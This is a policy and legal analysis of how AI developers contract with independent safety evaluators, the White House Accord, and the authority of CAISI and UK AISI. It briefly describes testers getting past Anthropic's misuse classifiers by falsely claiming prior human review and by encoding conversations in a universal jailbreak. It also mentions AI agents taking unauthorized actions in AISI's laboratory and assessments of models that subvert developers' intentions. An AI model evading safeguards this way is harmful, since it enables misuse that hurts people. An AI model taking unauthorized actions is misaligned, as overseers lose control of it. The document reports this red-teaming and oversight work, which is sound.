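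Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

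The news agency had also seen a contract that let a developer block an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Technology companies put this clause in many of their contracts, usually with little harm, but in a safety evaluation the confidential information may be the evidence that the model is dangerous.

METR, which had tested models for both companies, proposed its own terms on October 14. Reuters summarizes them as private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. For experiments on unreleased models, METR thought evaluators should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. Evaluators had already asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including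 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

METR's terms would be fairly easy to enforce, because an evaluator that may tell the public what the developer refused to show it can put pressure on the developer without suing. However, "timely" is vague, and a number of days would be better.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter.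 Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained. In return, binding agreements restrict the METR team, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

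Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The third adds employee-like access, and in October METR was the only evaluator in it. Newer partners generally stay in the lower tiers until they have shown that they can keep secrets and do the work. SecureBio started in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterward.

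Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent of it, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of work by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued publicly against such commercial ties. Anthropic thinks that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. METR accepts free access to the large developers' models but no funding from them. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Its critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, point instead to METR's roots in the AI safety movement, with which Anthropic also has ties.

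### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes models' internals.

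Apollo's terms are the best documented, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

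Information from employees is subject to stricter rules. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo can suggest candidates. If another employee approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

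OpenAI described its plans with METR in more tentative language. It "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR, one of misbehavior in its largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and one of its monitoring systems, and it has "preliminarily agreed" to the second. A court would hesitate to find a firm promise in those words, although the signed agreement may be firmer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

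| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and its other assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion by models | METR: one training run, and monitoring. Transluce: gaps in alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals during training |
| Exclusions | Customer data, privileged information, most architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; staff not approved; items withheld for feasibility, security or intellectual property | METR: other training runs, in the first phase. Transluce: models, documents and staff not approved. Goodfire: not reported |
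| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports; limits on what employees say | Allowed after redaction; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information; details not reported |
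| Payment | METR takes no developer funding, but gets free model access | Not reported | METR: as with Anthropic. Others: not reported |
| Termination | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Without the termination clauses, nobody outside these organizations can tell whether Anthropic would breach its contract by sending the METR team home tomorrow.

Critics of OpenAI's program focus on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to, but that the program does not fulfill Altman's promise.

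### Redaction in practice

Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions even though they depend on a developer's goodwill. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticized its analytical rigor.

Readers may have trouble checking a conclusion when the developer removes the evidence behind it. On November 5 METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had provided interviews and sensitive data for this work, which was separate from the embedded program. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially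 sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. The risk of speeding up other developers is a real safety reason for secrecy, but withholding the details also benefits Anthropic's business.

Evaluators may also soften a report themselves, and a publication clause can do little to prevent this. After investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that when drafting the report they had taken into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting investigators after the next incident.

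### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive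 details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full, added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no specifics, saying that employment matters are private, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

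Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed with METR in November, though for less than METR had proposed.

A contract between a developer and an evaluator does not automatically protect the employees who talk to the evaluator. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. California's whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to the authorities or to someone with responsibility inside the company, and METR is neither. An evaluator could ask for a clause that forbids retaliation and that employees can enforce themselves. Private interviews would also help, since the employer would not know who had said what.

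### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

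Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that it has no legal weight. According to the article, the Accord says what companies "should" do and adds that it may make sense to turn the recommendations into law later. OpenAI still cites the Accord as one of the commitments behind its November agreements.

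The companies added dates at a meeting with administration officials on December 3. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

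### Whether anyone could enforce the Accord

The government would have trouble enforcing the Accord as a contract. The president called it morally binding, which is good evidence that nobody intended legal obligations, and "should" is weak language for a promise. The companies probably hoped to avoid regulation by signing, but the government did not promise them that. The December dates are more definite, but definiteness is only one of the requirements for a contract.

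An evaluator or a worried citizen would be in an even weaker position. Someone outside a contract can sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, but only if the parties meant to give that person rights. Courts are especially reluctant to find that intent when a company has made promises to a government for the public's benefit. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), the federal government had contracted with several companies to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. Residents sued, claiming the companies had not done so. The California Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to enforce the contracts, even though these were real contracts backed by government money.

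A claim based on reliance is not much stronger. If an evaluator hired staff because six companies had said they would each engage an auditor, a court would probably find its reliance unreasonable, since no company had promised to choose that evaluator. Reliance on Altman's promise of employee-like access would probably be unreasonable too, at least until OpenAI had named a partner and discussed terms. A member of the public who merely felt safer because of the promise would not have relied on it in a way that a court could compensate.

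That leaves the laws against deceptive statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about something material to their choices, and it has long treated broken privacy promises this way. It settled such charges with Facebook in 2012, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 over alleged violations of the resulting order. The process is usually slow because a company first accepts an order and faces heavy penalties only if it violates that order. Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act. California's consumer laws let them sue only if they lost money or property because of the deception, and few people could prove that they bought a chatbot subscription because of the Accord.

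These laws also punish misleading statements rather than broken promises as such. A company that planned to hire an auditor, changed its mind and said so openly has probably deceived nobody. The legal risk is greater when a company announces an independent audit but its auditor saw only selected documents.

Vague pledges and revisable policies make deception harder to prove. In 2023 leading companies promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* recounts that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that some people argued this was not a breach because the pledge set no deadline. Anthropic promised in its 2023 safety policy to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety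 Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company had released a model under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Asked why, Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

Investors may have the strongest claims. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a material false statement in its registration statement, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. A company could therefore be liable if the registration statement said that independent auditors had full access to its models and they did not. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters describes OpenAI as another candidate for a major listing.

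## Agreements with government testing institutes

Several companies that signed the White House Accord let government scientists test their models under separate agreements with CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. They did not promise this access in the accord itself.

A private evaluator such as METR needs little more than the developer's consent, because a private body may do anything the law does not forbid. An American federal agency may do only what Congress has authorized, so CAISI needs legal authority to test models and to make the agreement, as well as a developer willing to supply the model. This is enough for CAISI to test lawfully, but the developer's consent gives it no power over the developer.

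### The statutes behind CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has no statute of its own that sets out its responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026, so it relies on NIST's authority.

Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* lists the main provisions governing NIST, including section 272 of Title 15 of the US Code. That section lets NIST help industry develop technology and enter into contracts, including cooperative research arrangements, to further its purposes. In January 2021, Congress passed a law adding a section on AI, which directs NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack fits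 fairly well within this work, since developing ways to measure dangerous abilities involves trying to measure some. Neither section lets NIST order a company to provide a model.

The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 gives federal laboratories another way to work with companies, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and expertise to a specified project. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner. The Act forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets it gets from the partner, and it allows some commercially valuable results to be kept confidential for up to five years. These protections might reassure a developer worried about leaks more than an informal promise would.

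The Biden administration set up the institute after issuing an executive order on AI in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute continued because NIST's statutes still authorized its work. That June, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed the institute and gave it a new list of tasks, one of which was to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers.

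A secretary can rewrite such a list without asking Congress. By October 2026 the administration had changed the center's name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is an executive order that told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) mentions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the voluntary agreements among the center's tasks. Most of the events below happened while the center was called CAISI.

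Members of Congress have tried since at least 2024 to establish the center in statute. The Senate's *Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) was an early attempt, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that no such bill had passed. A House committee took up another, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in late June. According to Transformer, the bill would write the center's current work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, making the center harder to abolish. It would also commission a study of whether the center needs more authority, but developers could still refuse to provide a model.

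### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The U.S. AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other parts of the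 government take part. CAISI can therefore check answers against secret information on subjects other than nuclear weapons, such as cyberweapons, while a private evaluator would struggle to do so.

### What kind of agreements they are

The best evidence suggests that the agreements are memoranda of understanding. NIST used that term for both agreements in 2024. In May 2026 a spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs," according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The form of the other three agreements is less certain because NIST announced them only as "agreements."

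CAISI uses CRADAs for other work. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, it signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computation between organizations. That makes it a little more likely that "memorandum" was a deliberate choice of a looser form of agreement, though a memorandum can also supplement a CRADA.

The label alone does not show whether the promises are binding, and neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements. NIST's description suggests fairly loose obligations. It refers to "voluntary product improvements" and says the drafters built in flexibility to keep up with advances in AI. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has promised to submit every major model, how long the testing lasts or who decides what CAISI may publish.

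Within a week of announcing the three new agreements, the Commerce Department removed its page about them, and Reuters could not get an explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick for the reason in a letter that August. The administration has also withheld the text of the separate voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the text, alleges that the government has named no statute as the framework's basis.

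### What CAISI can do with a bad result

CAISI can report what it finds to the developer, and this sometimes works well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its classifiers, the filters meant to detect attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic gave the two institutes unprotected and protected versions of its models, details of how the safeguards were built, and the classifiers' live scores. The testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, by encoding the conversation so that the filters missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, instead of only blocking that particular technique.

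This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and it shows that a tester without legal power can change a product. The case is also a favorable one, because Anthropic wanted its filters to work and could fix them through engineering, without giving up a product. A finding that a model should not be released at all would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

CAISI can also pass its results to other agencies, some of which have legal powers that it lacks. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government who give regular feedback on its evaluations. However, Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. CAISI's staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department used export controls against the company in June 2026, and their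 results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

CAISI cannot order a developer to fix a model, delay its release or take it off the market. Emma Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry, because the agency describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Her first point is hard to dispute if oversight means the ability to stop something, but it is less persuasive as a criticism of the testing, which can find flaws even if no one has to fix them.

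Publishing a bad result could give it some effect, but CAISI's freedom to publish is doubtful. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026. The halt cannot have been complete, because NIST's website carries a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and Khanna cites a July assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models, so the institutes could download them without an agreement and had no confidential developer information to protect. By November the center had stopped publishing research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

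The same article reports that the center had no permanent director and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Supporters think the change could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, while critics worry that political staff could soften its findings to please the industry. Little prevents either outcome, because no statute defines the center's duties.

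### The legal position of UK AISI

Rishi Sunak's government set up the British institute in November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, without an Act of Parliament. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

British ministers need less statutory authority for this kind of work than American agencies do. A government department can generally do what a private person can, such as hire researchers and sign agreements, as long as it breaks no law and Parliament has approved the money. Lawyers call this the Ram doctrine, after an official who set it out in a 1945 memorandum, and judges have questioned how far it goes. Even on its broadest reading, it does not let a department demand access to a company's property. AISI therefore has quite secure authority to test a model but depends on the developer for access to it.

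The government has also published broader 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover security research and the use of AI in the economy and public services. Both state that they are not legally binding. The detailed terms on which AISI tests models do not appear to be public.

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. He also wanted to turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, giving it more independence from ministers. In July 2026 the publication Transformer still described the institute as lacking direct regulatory powers.

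AISI has nonetheless had more visible effect than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Money probably explains part of this. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press, which excludes a federal technology loan, puts it at about eight times. AISI also has more than three times the staff, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. Legal power cannot explain the difference, since both institutes depend on consent.

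### Anthropic's Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. The model had looser safeguards than the models offered to the public. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model before the release, although comparable American organizations had received it.

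AISI had good reason to expect access to the model. It had tested an early version of Mythos that April, and Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August the institute had also caught agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models taking unauthorized actions in its laboratory.

TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was a first for Anthropic. ITPro's claim is safer, because Google told *Time* in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after release.

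The British government did not deny the report. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic," and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before. An official statement therefore supports the account of OpenAI's cooperation, while the account of Anthropic's refusal comes from one newspaper's report, which Anthropic had not contradicted either. It is also a little unclear whether Anthropic refused. ITPro and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) report that Anthropic declined to submit the model, which implies that somebody asked for it, while TNW reports only that Anthropic did not provide it.

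The motive for withholding Mythos 5.1 is much less certain. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist and that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. According to Semafor, people in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The suspicion was reasonable, since in June the administration had briefly cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models, and Muncaster reported that it had blocked testing bodies outside the United States. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked Mythos 5.1, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 that same week after months of talks. But Anthropic had given no public explanation, and the officials' suspicion is not evidence that anyone in Washington asked for Mythos 5.1 to be withheld. OpenAI's decision to share Astra is evidence against a general American policy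 of withholding models, at least at that point.

Commentators disagreed about what the episode meant for the institute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such episodes because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought any British strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious." Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, an American test was not a full substitute for a British one. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

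McBride's argument is a problem for Newton-Rex's proposal. A British law could perhaps require a test before a company offers a model in Britain, but if the company's own government objected to the test, the company might keep the model out of Britain. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected partners in any case.

Nobody in the British government publicly accused Anthropic of breaking an agreement. If AISI's terms resemble the published memoranda, Anthropic had no legal duty to provide Mythos 5.1. The absence of one model also does not establish a policy of withholding models from the institute. By October, AISI was testing new frontier models again, although the only known example was Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

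### Day ten in Washington and London

Suppose the tester who found the power grid attack works for CAISI under a memorandum. CAISI's claim to the other twenty days depends on the memorandum's wording, as a private evaluator's claim would depend on its agreement. If the memorandum is binding, the Justice Department could sue on the government's behalf, though probably too late to affect the release.

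CAISI is better placed than a nonprofit to get the warning to people who can act on it. It could tell the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, which works with utilities on grid security. A call from a senior official might persuade the developer to restore access or postpone the release. CAISI could not require either, and any other agency with an applicable legal power would have to decide whether to use it.

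Warning the public would be harder. The memorandum may require confidentiality, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. A bare statement that the model gives usable help with grid attacks might not reveal a trade secret, but the prompts and transcripts offered as proof could. The tester's superiors would also have to be willing to publish.

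A tester at AISI would have no better claim to the remaining days of testing. The institute has close links with ministers and with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises British infrastructure operators on cyberattacks, and could take the result to both. The developer might object to a public warning, but English courts can excuse a breach of confidence when disclosure is in the public interest. A short warning to grid operators would be more likely to qualify than a published transcript of the attack plan. The developer could respond by withholding its next model, in which case the institute could not begin testing it.

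## Why agreement cannot give a public body legal power

Suppose CAISI's memorandum with a developer includes a clause that lets CAISI order the developer to continue a test or postpone a release until the test ends, and fine it $1 million for each day it refuses. Even if the developer's chief executive reads the clause carefully and signs willingly, CAISI would have no legal power to issue the orders or impose the fine. A public body has only the powers that law gives it, and a company's agreement cannot add to them. At most, the company has made promises that a court might enforce.

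Much of the doctrine comes from cases about courts, because litigants sometimes agree to use a court that has no authority over their dispute.

### Subject-matter and personal jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is the range of matters and people over which a court or agency has legal authority. A US federal court needs subject-matter jurisdiction, which is authority over the type of case, and personal jurisdiction, which is authority over the particular defendant. The Constitution and Congress allow federal courts to hear only certain types of case, such as claims under federal law and claims for more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. If an evaluator and a developer are both citizens of California, they generally have to take an ordinary contract dispute to a state court, even if their contract chooses a federal court.

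The Supreme Court already treated it as obvious in *People's Bank v. Calhoun* (1880) that litigants cannot give a federal court power by consent. If they could, the Court warned, federal courts would become "the common resort of persons who have no right" to be there. In *Neirbo Co. v. Bethlehem Shipbuilding Corp.* (1939), Justice Felix Frankfurter explained that Congress grants federal courts their power, so litigants cannot confer it. Rules about where a trial takes place, by contrast, exist for the litigants' convenience, so a defendant can give up an objection to being sued in the wrong district.

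A defendant can give up an objection to personal jurisdiction. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinee* (1982), a mining company sued a group of foreign insurers in Pennsylvania. The insurers argued that the court had no authority over them, then repeatedly failed to produce documents that might have shown whether they did business there, so the trial judge treated personal jurisdiction as established. The Supreme Court upheld the decision because the requirement protects the defendant's own liberty, and a defendant can waive that protection deliberately or lose it through conduct. Subject-matter jurisdiction, however, comes from the Constitution and statutes, so the parties cannot create it by agreement or conduct.

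Defendants often waive personal jurisdiction. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* lists several ways that the Supreme Court recognized in 1982, including appearing voluntarily, suing in the same state's courts and agreeing to jurisdiction in a contract. The article adds that the Court has since treated personal jurisdiction as protecting the states from one another as well as protecting defendants. But the Court still accepts consent. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), it allowed Pennsylvania to treat a railroad's registration to do business there as consent to lawsuits in its courts.

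Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, had explained how the two rules fit together in a passage that Frankfurter quoted. A company that appoints someone to receive lawsuits on its behalf makes a real contract and gives real consent. That consent gives the court authority over the company, but it does not enlarge the range of cases the court may hear. Similarly, a developer that consents to testing can give up its own objections but cannot add to the agency's legal powers.

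### Objections after losing

People who agree to a court's authority often change their minds once they lose or expect to lose. In *Reale International v. Nigeria*, the defendants challenged a federal court's jurisdiction despite having signed a stipulation about jurisdiction. The appeals court treated it as settled that consent cannot create jurisdiction. In *Giannakos v. M/V Bravo Trader*, another appeals court accepted that one side had used delaying tactics, but held that those tactics could not affect the question of jurisdiction. If the trial court lacked jurisdiction over the original dispute, it also could not enforce the parties' settlement.

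Courts will set aside a judgment for this reason, as a recent case shows. Parents sued Hain Celestial over baby food that they linked to their child's autism, and a federal judge rejected their claims. An appeals court threw out that judgment because the judge lacked jurisdiction. In February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed, which let the suit restart in state court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Let Baby Food Liability Suit Advance in State Court* (2026). The Court did not accept efficiency or finality as a reason to keep the case. A note by the law firm HeplerBroom, *Supreme Court Reaffirms Strict Limits of Federal Jurisdiction in Removed Cases*, warns defense lawyers that a jurisdictional mistake can erase years of litigation.

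The one important exception is that a party that had a fair chance to contest subject-matter jurisdiction usually cannot reopen the question in a separate lawsuit once the judgment is final. People may therefore have to obey a judgment from a court that lacked jurisdiction. The exception exists because disputes have to end at some point, not because the parties' agreement gives the court power. It would not help CAISI, which has no statutory procedure for issuing orders to developers and so has no orders that could become final.

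### Agencies and the President

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similarly strict rule to a federal agency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted state regulators to use its methods for calculating depreciation (the loss in value of telephone equipment over time) when they set prices for in-state calls. The choice of method affected customers' bills, because depreciation made up 10% to 15% of the revenue companies needed from those calls. The FCC's supporters argued that the states' methods would frustrate national telephone policy.

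The Court held that Congress had denied the FCC this authority, whatever the merits of the agency's policy. An agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power, and it "may not confer power upon itself." The case was a dispute between federal and state regulators, so the Court did not have to consider whether a company's consent could give an agency power. But if an agency cannot expand its own powers, a company's consent seems unlikely to expand them, because the company has no power to regulate the industry that it could pass on.

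Presidents need legal authority too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents extensive powers over foreign transactions in an emergency, did not authorize President Trump to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to NIST's statutes, which authorize CAISI to do research but not to give companies orders.

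### Mistaken assurances by officials

Courts do not let estoppel enlarge a public body's legal power. Estoppel stops people from going back on their words or conduct when someone else has reasonably relied on them. A developer that had followed CAISI's instructions for two years could still dispute CAISI's power to give them.

Most of the cases concern officials who made promises they had no power to make. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), local representatives of a government agency told Idaho farmers that the agency would insure their reseeded wheat, although a regulation excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the farmers lost in the Supreme Court. The result was harsh, but a ruling for the farmers would have let local representatives change the rules on public money by misdescribing them. In a comparable English case, *Southend-on-Sea Corporation v Hodgson (Wickford)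 Ltd* (1961), an official had told a company that it did not need planning permission. The court held that his statement did not prevent the planning authority from later deciding otherwise.

English courts now sometimes hold public bodies to their promises under a separate doctrine, legitimate expectation. It can require a body to use its powers fairly, but it does not normally require the body to act beyond them.

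### The English rule and the EU's principle of conferral

English law is at least as clear about consent. In *Essex County Council v Essex Incorporated Congregational Church Union* (1963), the parties had tried to give jurisdiction by agreement to the Lands Tribunal, which Parliament had created to decide certain land disputes. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that they could not. Lord Reid called it "a fundamental principle" that consent cannot give a statutory court or tribunal any power beyond its limits. He added that a party who had consented could still argue later that the tribunal had acted without jurisdiction.

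Estates Gazette reported a case in which a judge fixed the terms on which several occupiers could stay in their homes, giving some of them ten years. Nobody questioned his jurisdiction at the time. The appeal judges still allowed a lawyer to argue that the most he could grant was five years with a three-year extension, because parties cannot give a court jurisdiction by consent.

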